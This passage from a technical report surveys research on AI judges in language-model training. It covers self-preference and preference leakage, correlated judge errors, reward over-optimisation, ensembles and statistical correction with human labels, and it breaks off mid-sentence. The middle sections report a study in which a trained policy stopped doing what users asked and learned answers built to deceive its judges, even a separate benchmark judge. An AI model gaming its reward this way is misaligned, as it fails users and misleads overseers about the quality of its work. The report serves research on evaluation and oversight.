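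But a model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at judging solutions to it. If it tosses a coin, it will choose its own wrong answer over a correct one half the time, with no favouritism at all. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. With $o_J$ for the judge's own answer, $o_K$ for the other model's, $o_R$ for the better answer that both lose to, and $s_J$ for the probability that the judge chooses the first answer listed, self-preference is the average of

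$$s_J(x,o_J,o_R)-s_J(x,o_K,o_R).$$

They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and over 37,000 comparisons. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and in about half of the cases the rest was no longer statistically significant. These are some of the results:

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
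| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, competition maths | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |

The 90% figure makes the remaining bias seem smaller than it is, because the original figure counted every mistake in the judge's own favour as self-preference. An excess of 20 points is still large. This excess appeared mostly in larger models, which rarely answer wrongly, so the two Qwen figures in the table rest on only 20 and 50 questions. For general instructions, translation and summaries, AI models also decided which answer was better.

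*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that self-preference fell when the judge reasoned in writing first, but the effect was inconsistent with the corrected measure. For Qwen models, reasoning seemed to increase self-preference.

#### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference among answers of about the same quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. From this they subtracted how often the judge chose a designated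 answer in both orders when two other models had written the pair.

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, an excess of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a deficit of 22.9 points. The average over all 20 models was an excess of less than 2 points.

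The subtraction doesn't remove a judge's general taste for features such as length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By definition, the baseline includes each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so a taste for long answers helps one answer as much as it hurts the other. If LongCat wrote in a style that most judges like, it would therefore get a high score without favouring itself. Checking how often other judges choose LongCat's answers in the same pairs would show whether this happened. The pairs treated as equal also weren't exactly equal, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer.

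The researchers then had four of the most biased models choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This reduced the excess by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less.

In ordinary preference training, the policy writes both answers, so the judge has no answer of its own to favour, but it may still favour answers that resemble what it would write. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggests that the cause is familiarity, meaning that judges overrate text they would have been likely to write themselves. If so, a judge should also overrate answers from a smaller model that has learned to write like it.

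### Judges and their students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the resulting students against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

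Their leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this percentage for the two students. If the students are otherwise equal and ties are excluded, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

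That was the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with the Mistral students, and it was 27.9% with the Qwen ones. For Llama and Gemini, the scores were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were −0.1% and 1.7%, so there was almost no effect. The score only detects differences between two judges, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama judged fairly. They may have liked the same style.

The effect shrank as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers. That model was GPT-4o or Gemini, except in the second row, where it was a copy of Mistral fine-tuned on the judge's answers:

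| How the judge was related to the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer was itself a student of the judge | 19.3% and 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

The bias also grew as a single model's answers made up a larger share of the training data, and it did not clearly disappear below any threshold. It was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as maths.

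When Li and colleagues asked the judges which answers came from their own students, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for much of the bias. (The starting score is lower here because these tests used Gemini 2.0 as a judge.)

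#### Imitation had the friendlier evaluator

Judge models favored a model trained on their preference labels much less than one trained on their answers. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral on answers written by people, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4o's or Gemini's labels for pairs of Mistral's own answers. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the judge's answers. A score of 5.2% is equivalent to winning about 53% of the related judge's comparisons.

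This weakens the case for imitation in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. GPT-4 probably overrated the policies trained on its labels, and overrated the policies that imitated it even more. People might have preferred the policies trained on its labels, at least for the base models where imitation won narrowly. The size of this bias is hard to guess, since leakage was large for some pairs of judges and absent for others. But the bias is unlikely to explain why imitating GPT-4 beat imitating GPT-3.5, a much weaker model.

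### Judges from different developers

The obvious remedy is to use an evaluator from a different developer. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained policies on GPT-4o's labels and scored them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This should remove most of the bias toward related models, but if the labeller and the evaluator make the same mistake, a policy that learns it will still score higher for it.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more than 33% of the time. Models from the same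 company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked a correct answer as wrong when they would have answered differently.

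In the most recent study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. In a larger comparison that included three Gemini models, the correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different developers and 0.40 between the Gemini models, so choosing a judge from another company made almost no difference to how correlated the errors were.

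If two judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. When the two agree, there is still a 5% chance that both are wrong, compared with under 1% if their errors were independent.

Mistakes in the benchmark's reference labels could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. Suppose two judges make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Both judges will usually disagree with the wrong labels, and this alone produces a measured correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random for ten judges based on small open models, and the correlation barely changed. But those judges were wrong on over a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels matter much less for them than for judges that are right 92% of the time.

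#### Adding more judges

If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their votes contain about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. For the three frontier judges, this is 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of questions about what can be inferred from a text, with 100 human answers to each question. On the main set, the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. The figure for human annotators on the three sets was between 4.0 and 5.8.

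Voting also brought little or no gain in accuracy. On the main set, the panel matched the human majority 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best judge from the same human answers, and a developer might have picked a worse one. When all nine judges agreed on the main set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

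Running several copies of one model helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a jury of five copies of the small Qwen3-1.7B was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single copy.

Mixing strong and weak judges adds independent information. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier judges and small open ones correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different developers still did better on their own, at 93.3%. The mixed panel did best, at 71.3%, on a second dataset about safety, where the frontier judges were much less accurate.

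However, a more independent judge isn't always a better check. Suppose a developer uses a second judge to check one that is 92% accurate, and has people review every pair on which the two disagree. Based on the averages above, a small open judge that is right 66% of the time would catch about 55% of the first judge's errors, but people would have to review 35 of every 100 pairs. A second frontier judge would catch only about 40% of the errors, but people would review only 6 or 7 of every 100 pairs, and the first judge would be wrong on half of those.

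## What happens when a policy is trained against a judge

Developers check a judge on existing answers, but training then changes the answers the policy writes. The policy writes more of whatever the judge scores highly, including answers the judge overrates. Such answers may be very rare in the data on which the judge did well.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers has a flaw that the judge mistakes for a strength and rewards by 1.5 more than every other answer. A test set of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no flawed answers, and one would lower the judge's measured accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But with $\beta=0.1$, training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, so 99.7% of the trained policy's answers have the flaw.

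As a policy trains, its answers become less like the ones its reward model was trained on, which is how the reward models in Google's comparison went out of date. Having the judge score answers directly avoids an outdated reward model, but the judge still has to score answers unlike any that people have checked its scores on.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with reward models trained on human labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 that differed only in their random seeds (five for pretraining, combined with five for learning from the labels). The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out pairs; for summaries, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. As the researchers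 trained a policy with one of the reward models, the 25 agreed less and less about how to rank its new summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Training had led the policy away from ordinary answers, to ones that the labels gave too little information to score consistently.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive, because detecting a small change in quality takes many votes at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and then optimised policies against them. Because the gold model could score any number of answers, they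 could track the "true" reward throughout optimisation.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

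The constant $a$ roughly sets the early gain and $b$ the later decline, and both differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient used elsewhere in this report. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which only picks among the starting policy's answers, the KL divergence depends on $n$ alone and equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. The researchers chose the first formula using $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000 answers per prompt.

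Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distances at which the gold score peaks. With best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and falls back to the starting policy's level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$, and falls back to the starting policy's level at about 2.7 times that distance.

In practice, best-of-$n$ seldom loses its whole gain, because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$. If the gold score peaked at about 150 answers, it would take roughly 24 million answers to bring it back to its starting value. Reinforcement learning reaches that point much more easily. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaked at step 400, it would return to its starting value by about step 1,090.

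#### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the learned reward don't explain the fall by themselves. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher learned rewards would still raise the true reward, only more slowly. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, the true reward would rise half as much as the learned reward.

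Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to distribution shift. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in that data. The biased judge in the earlier two-judge calculation failed in the same way.

Larger reward models and more labels both softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance.

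In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier, but at any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's choices used in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not remove the over-optimisation.

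In all of these experiments, the "true" reward is a score from another model. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because even a policy with a perfect score from the gold model could disappoint people wherever that model's labels differ from what people want. The crowd workers in AlpacaFarm also liked the policies more at first and less later, which is some human evidence for the same curve. But for AI judges, the gap between the gold scorer and people mattered a great deal.

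### Qwen judges and a gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale repeated the design with language models as judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges, which were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

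Some of the small judges learned to output only a score, while others learned to write out their reasoning before scoring. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them more the closer their scores came to the gold judge's. Cost limited the reasoning judges to at most 8 billion parameters.

The trained judges then supplied the only reward for three policies that already followed instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. For each prompt, a policy wrote eight answers, the judge scored them, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward was a probability-weighted average score, as in Google's direct scoring. Training ran for up to 1,200 steps. With a reasoning judge, this took about 120 hours on 64 graphics processors, half of which ran only the judge.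 During training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

#### Judges that only gave a score

With judges that didn't reason, the result resembled the one from 2022. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then dropped sharply. This happened with all three policies and all four sizes of judge. A larger judge generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the drop, but didn't prevent it.

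Liu and colleagues tried to stop the drop by adding a KL penalty when training the Llama policy against the 14B judge. They tested four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the gold scores fell with each.

They also tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. The gold judge wrote a rubric for every prompt, and the 14B judge used these rubrics when it was learning to score and again when the policies were trained against it. The rubrics helped the 14B judge imitate the gold judge, particularly before the 14B judge had trained on any gold scores, but the policies' gold scores still collapsed.

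#### Judges that reasoned first

The gold judge gave much higher scores to policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges. The scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then climbed quickly to very high levels. By this measure alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem.

The researchers then read about 100 answers written by the Llama policy after 1,100 steps of training with the 4B judge. The policy had stopped doing what users asked, and these answers were consistently designed to mislead a judge about their quality. The gold judge already had instructions to give very low scores to answers written to trick it. The researchers changed those instructions several times, adding rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the gold judge still gave the answers high scores.

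The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult practical prompts, and the two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

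A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to deceive its judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts, about level with o3 on both.

Unlike the gold judge, GPT-4.1 compares two answers instead of scoring one, and the benchmark has its own prompts. But both judges come from OpenAI, so the experiment doesn't establish whether another company's judge would have been fooled. The benchmark also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to deceive.

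#### What the reasoning contributed

The high gold scores depended on training the judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of that reasoning, the policies' gold scores fell much as they had with judges that didn't reason. Using an untrained Qwen3 4B that reasoned before scoring as the judge brought only a small improvement. Even with imitation training, gold scores under the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7B, peaked higher than under its non-reasoning counterpart but then declined.

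The amount of reasoning the judge did also affected the policy's gold scores. The researchers had the gold judge reason at low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B judge on each set of examples. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring. Policies trained against the low-effort judge had the largest drop in gold scores, those trained against the medium-effort judge did better, and those trained against the high-effort judge scored highest.

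Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold judge's reasoning, and not just its scores, may be critical for training a good judge. But a judge trained this way may only look good because it shares the gold judge's weaknesses. A judge that copies another judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, and a policy that learns to exploit the copy will then exploit the original. If so, the other judges had weaknesses that the gold judge didn't share, and exploiting them lowered the gold score.

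Both explanations could be partly right. The slow rise over the first several hundred steps may have been real improvement, with the reasoning judges blocking cruder tricks that worked on the other judges. Human ratings of the policies from before the sudden climb would help settle this, but the study measured progress only with scores from models.

For a developer, the reasoning judges produced the more dangerous failure, because the training reward, the gold score and a public benchmark all indicated success. A falling gold score would have been a warning. People would presumably reject answers that ignore their requests, so the gold judge's scores must have differed greatly from human preferences in this case.

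### Agreement does not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues had measured how closely each judge matched the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}.$$

Like Cohen's kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can also count a near miss as better than a wide one. The table gives it multiplied by 100:

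| Qwen3 judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |

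Agreement with the gold judge, shown in the middle column, did not predict the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement was one of the failures, and the 4B judge in the fifth row beat three judges that agreed with the gold judge more. Some of these small differences may be luck, since there were only 738 answers.

Agreement with the gold judge predicted a policy's gold score better among judges of the same kind. In the test of reasoning effort, policies trained against judges with higher agreement also received higher gold scores. A developer can therefore learn something from comparing the agreement of two versions of one judge, but much less from comparing that of judges that work in different ways.

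This is because the test answers came from other language models and included few or none of the deceptive answers that the policies later learned to write. A more useful test would also consider what the policy is likely to write. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied maths training with planted flaws. It multiplied how often the policy produced each flaw by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. This product was a better predictor than the judge's accuracy of which flaw the policy would exploit first.

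### Fresh labels for the policy's current answers

If the problem is that the policy has left the labelled data behind, an obvious remedy is to label its new answers and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout, the gold score rises by

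$$b\,d\log k.$$

The gold score is $b\,d^*$ at the distance where a single round peaks. At that distance, two rounds would raise it by 69% and four rounds by 139%. Each extra round adds less than the one before.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. In each round, this model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on the labels and optimised a small policy against it.

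In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large divergences. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every training setup the researchers tried.

The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. Part of that advantage came from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many labels as the first. But training on only the latest labels also prevented the collapse, with the same number of labels each round, so the newer labels themselves must have helped too. The first round may also have been unusually bad, because 1,000 comparisons is a very small set for training a reward model.

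Each round's starting point also mattered, and returning to the original policy every time was the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes that each round continues from the last but covers only a fraction of the distance. Continuing is probably much safer if every round stops before its own peak.

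In this experiment, the labeller was right by definition. Fresh labels correct the reward model where it has failed to learn the labeller's preferences, but they repeat the labeller's own errors. The judges in the experiments by Liu and colleagues scored every answer as soon as the policy had written it, so their feedback was always fresh, yet the policies still learned to exploit the judges.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that when the judge is updated alongside the policy, the two can settle on the same errors. It calls for an outside source of preferences to guard against this.

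Guo and colleagues' results with online DPO suggest that fresh AI labels can still help a lot when the judge is good enough for the task. Longer training against the same judge might have exposed flaws in it that didn't appear in their experiment.

### Several reward models instead of one

Another remedy is to score each answer with several reward models and distrust high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_5$: the average $\bar R$, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

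$$\bar R-\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(R_i-\bar R\big)^2.$$

Suppose four reward models give a bad answer 0.2 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 3.0, while all five give a decent answer 0.5. Averaging ranks the bad answer higher, at 0.76. The bad answer's lowest score is 0.2, and its penalised average with $\lambda=0.5$ is 0.13, so both cautious methods rank the decent answer higher. If all five models had given the bad answer 3.0, all three methods would have ranked it higher.

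The gold scorer was again a 7B reward model, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-$n$ sampling, the two cautious methods did not over-optimise even at 12,500 answers per prompt. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final gold score was about 75% higher than the average for single reward models, although simple averaging did over-optimise.

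With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation and ended with a clearly lower gold score. A strong enough KL penalty can therefore prevent the decline, but it also prevents much of the improvement.

These reward models had the same labels and the same pretraining, so penalising their disagreement could only remove errors that came from the random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members also differed in pretraining, but this did not eliminate the problem. Summaries became too short when the goal was factual accuracy and too long when it was general quality, and dialogue policies overused a few stock formats. Every reward model in the ensemble made the same mistake, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

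The same thing has happened when several language models served as evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model first learned to solve school maths problems from its own evaluations, and then from those of several models combined. The combined reward was smoother, but after enough training the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising. The problems have known answers, so this result, unlike most of the evidence here, doesn't depend on a gold judge.

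An ensemble of AI judges is most useful when the judges make different mistakes, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges often make the same ones. Training against such an ensemble rewards a policy for finding answers that all the judges wrongly favor.

### Stopping early

If the true reward peaks partway through training, a developer could stop there, but the learned reward keeps rising and so doesn't show where the peak is. The developer needs another measure to find it, and a second judge with the same blind spots is not enough. In most of the runs by Liu and colleagues, a second judge would have shown the decline, but with the reasoning judges its scores would have favored training for longer.

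People can provide the measure, though small declines are expensive to detect. Suppose the share of people who prefer the policy's answers to a baseline's falls from 60% to 55% between two stages of training. A developer needs about 1,500 independent votes at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. At the 67 cents per label that Lee and colleagues estimated, one comparison costs roughly $2,000. Checking at many points during training multiplies the cost, but it is still small compared with a contract for human training data.

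Larger failures take much less work to find. Anyone who read a dozen of the Llama policy's answers at step 1,100 would have seen that something was wrong. The sudden rise in its gold score was also a reason to read them, since policies rarely become much better at everything within a few hundred steps.

It's better to check for over-optimisation too early than too late. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, blending an over-optimised policy with an earlier version helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A developer who saves earlier versions can go back to one, but only if someone notices the decline.

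## Correcting AI labels with a small set of human ones

A developer can have people label some of the pairs that an AI judge has already labelled, measure the judge's error on those pairs, and subtract it from the results on the rest. Adding the human labels to the AI ones removes much less of the error. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer, the judge's estimate is 80%, and one label in five is human. The combined labels then give 78%, so most of the error remains. Google's researchers gained nothing from mixing the two kinds of label.

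### Correcting a win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's answers to the old one's. An AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new policy's answer 62% of the time. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs, chosen at random. On these, the judge picks the new policy 61% of the time and people pick it 55%. The judge overrates the new policy by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

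Write $z$ for a human label and $\tilde z$ for the judge's, each equal to 1 if the new policy's answer wins. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde z_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\tilde z_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs with only the judge's label and $n$ the number with both. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the $n$ pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs.

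Being right on average doesn't make the estimate precise. Suppose the judge and people disagree on 25% of the 500 pairs. For the gap to be 6 points, the judge must wrongly favour the new policy on 15.5% of pairs and the old one on 9.5%. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z-z)}{n}=\frac{0.236}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.246}{500},$$

which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the developer would have done slightly better to ignore the judge.

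The remedy is to give the judge less weight. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the best mixture of the corrected estimate and the plain human average. The corrected estimate gets the weight

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,\tilde z)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde z)},$$

which is 0.48 here. The mixed estimate is 55.5%, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Its variance is 23% lower than that of the human labels alone, which is as good as having 650 human labels instead of 500.

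The judge's 10,500 labels therefore replaced 150 human ones. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 price estimates, the judge's labels would cost about $630 and the human ones about $100. At Lambert's more recent prices, the judge's labels would cost at most $105 and the human ones at least $150, so using the judge would save money, though possibly as little as $45.

### How many human labels a judge can save

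More AI labels would hardly help. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can make $n$ randomly chosen human labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

of them, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. In the example $\rho$ is 0.49, so 500 human labels can be worth at most 660, even with unlimited AI labels.

If people and the judge each pick the new policy half the time, $\rho$ is simply twice the agreement rate minus one. The limits are then:

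| Judge's agreement with people | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 549 |
| 70% | 595 |
| 75% | 667 |
| 80% | 781 |
| 85% | 980 |
| 90% | 1,389 |
| 95% | 2,632 |

AI judges usually agree with people on less than 85% of open-ended comparisons, so in evaluations like this they rarely reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is partly because people disagree with each other. If 80% of people prefer the same answer on every pair, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice can only make 500 human labels as informative as 781.

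The best-known result from Dorner and colleagues is that the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. This limit holds when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the true score of the model under evaluation, meaning the new model is better at its task than the judge is at grading it. The worked example doesn't meet this condition, because the judge's 75% agreement is higher than the new policy's 55% score, so only the general limit applies. The last two rows of the table don't meet it either, which is why they exceed two.

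A judge is less useful when the model it grades scores high. If the model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time without finding a mistake. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can have almost any agreement rate and still save no human labels.

They also calculated the limit from real data. The limit came close to two in some cases when GPT-4 judged the models on MT-Bench, but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the limit was often much lower, and it exceeded two only when strong models graded a far weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. Larger savings are possible when grading is much easier than the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge.

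A developer also can't measure the judge's bias on one policy and reuse the figure for the next. In one test, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers, 84% of them correct, as the answer key for MMLU. They created better hypothetical models by replacing some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers with right ones. GPT-4's key ranked the models badly out of order. The reason is clearest with yes-or-no questions. If several models are right wherever the judge is, they differ only on the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each correct answer to those questions as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

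The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that includes the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates in the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of answer. If a developer has good outside evidence about those rates, this method could need even fewer human labels, but wrong assumptions would reintroduce bias.

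### Correcting the training loss

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia and colleagues apply the same correction to training. Their debiased DPO needs a large set of $N$ pairs with AI labels and a small set of $n$ pairs with both an AI label and a human one. Write $\ell_i(\pi,z)$ for the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on pair $i$ when the label is $z$. The method has four steps:

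1. Compute the average DPO loss on the AI labels.
2. On each pair with both labels, compute the loss once with the AI label and once with the human one. The average difference estimates how far the AI labels distort the loss.
3. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, weight each difference by $w_i$, which makes the small set resemble the large one.
4. Subtract the weighted average from the loss in step 1, and train the policy on the result.

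In one line, the loss is

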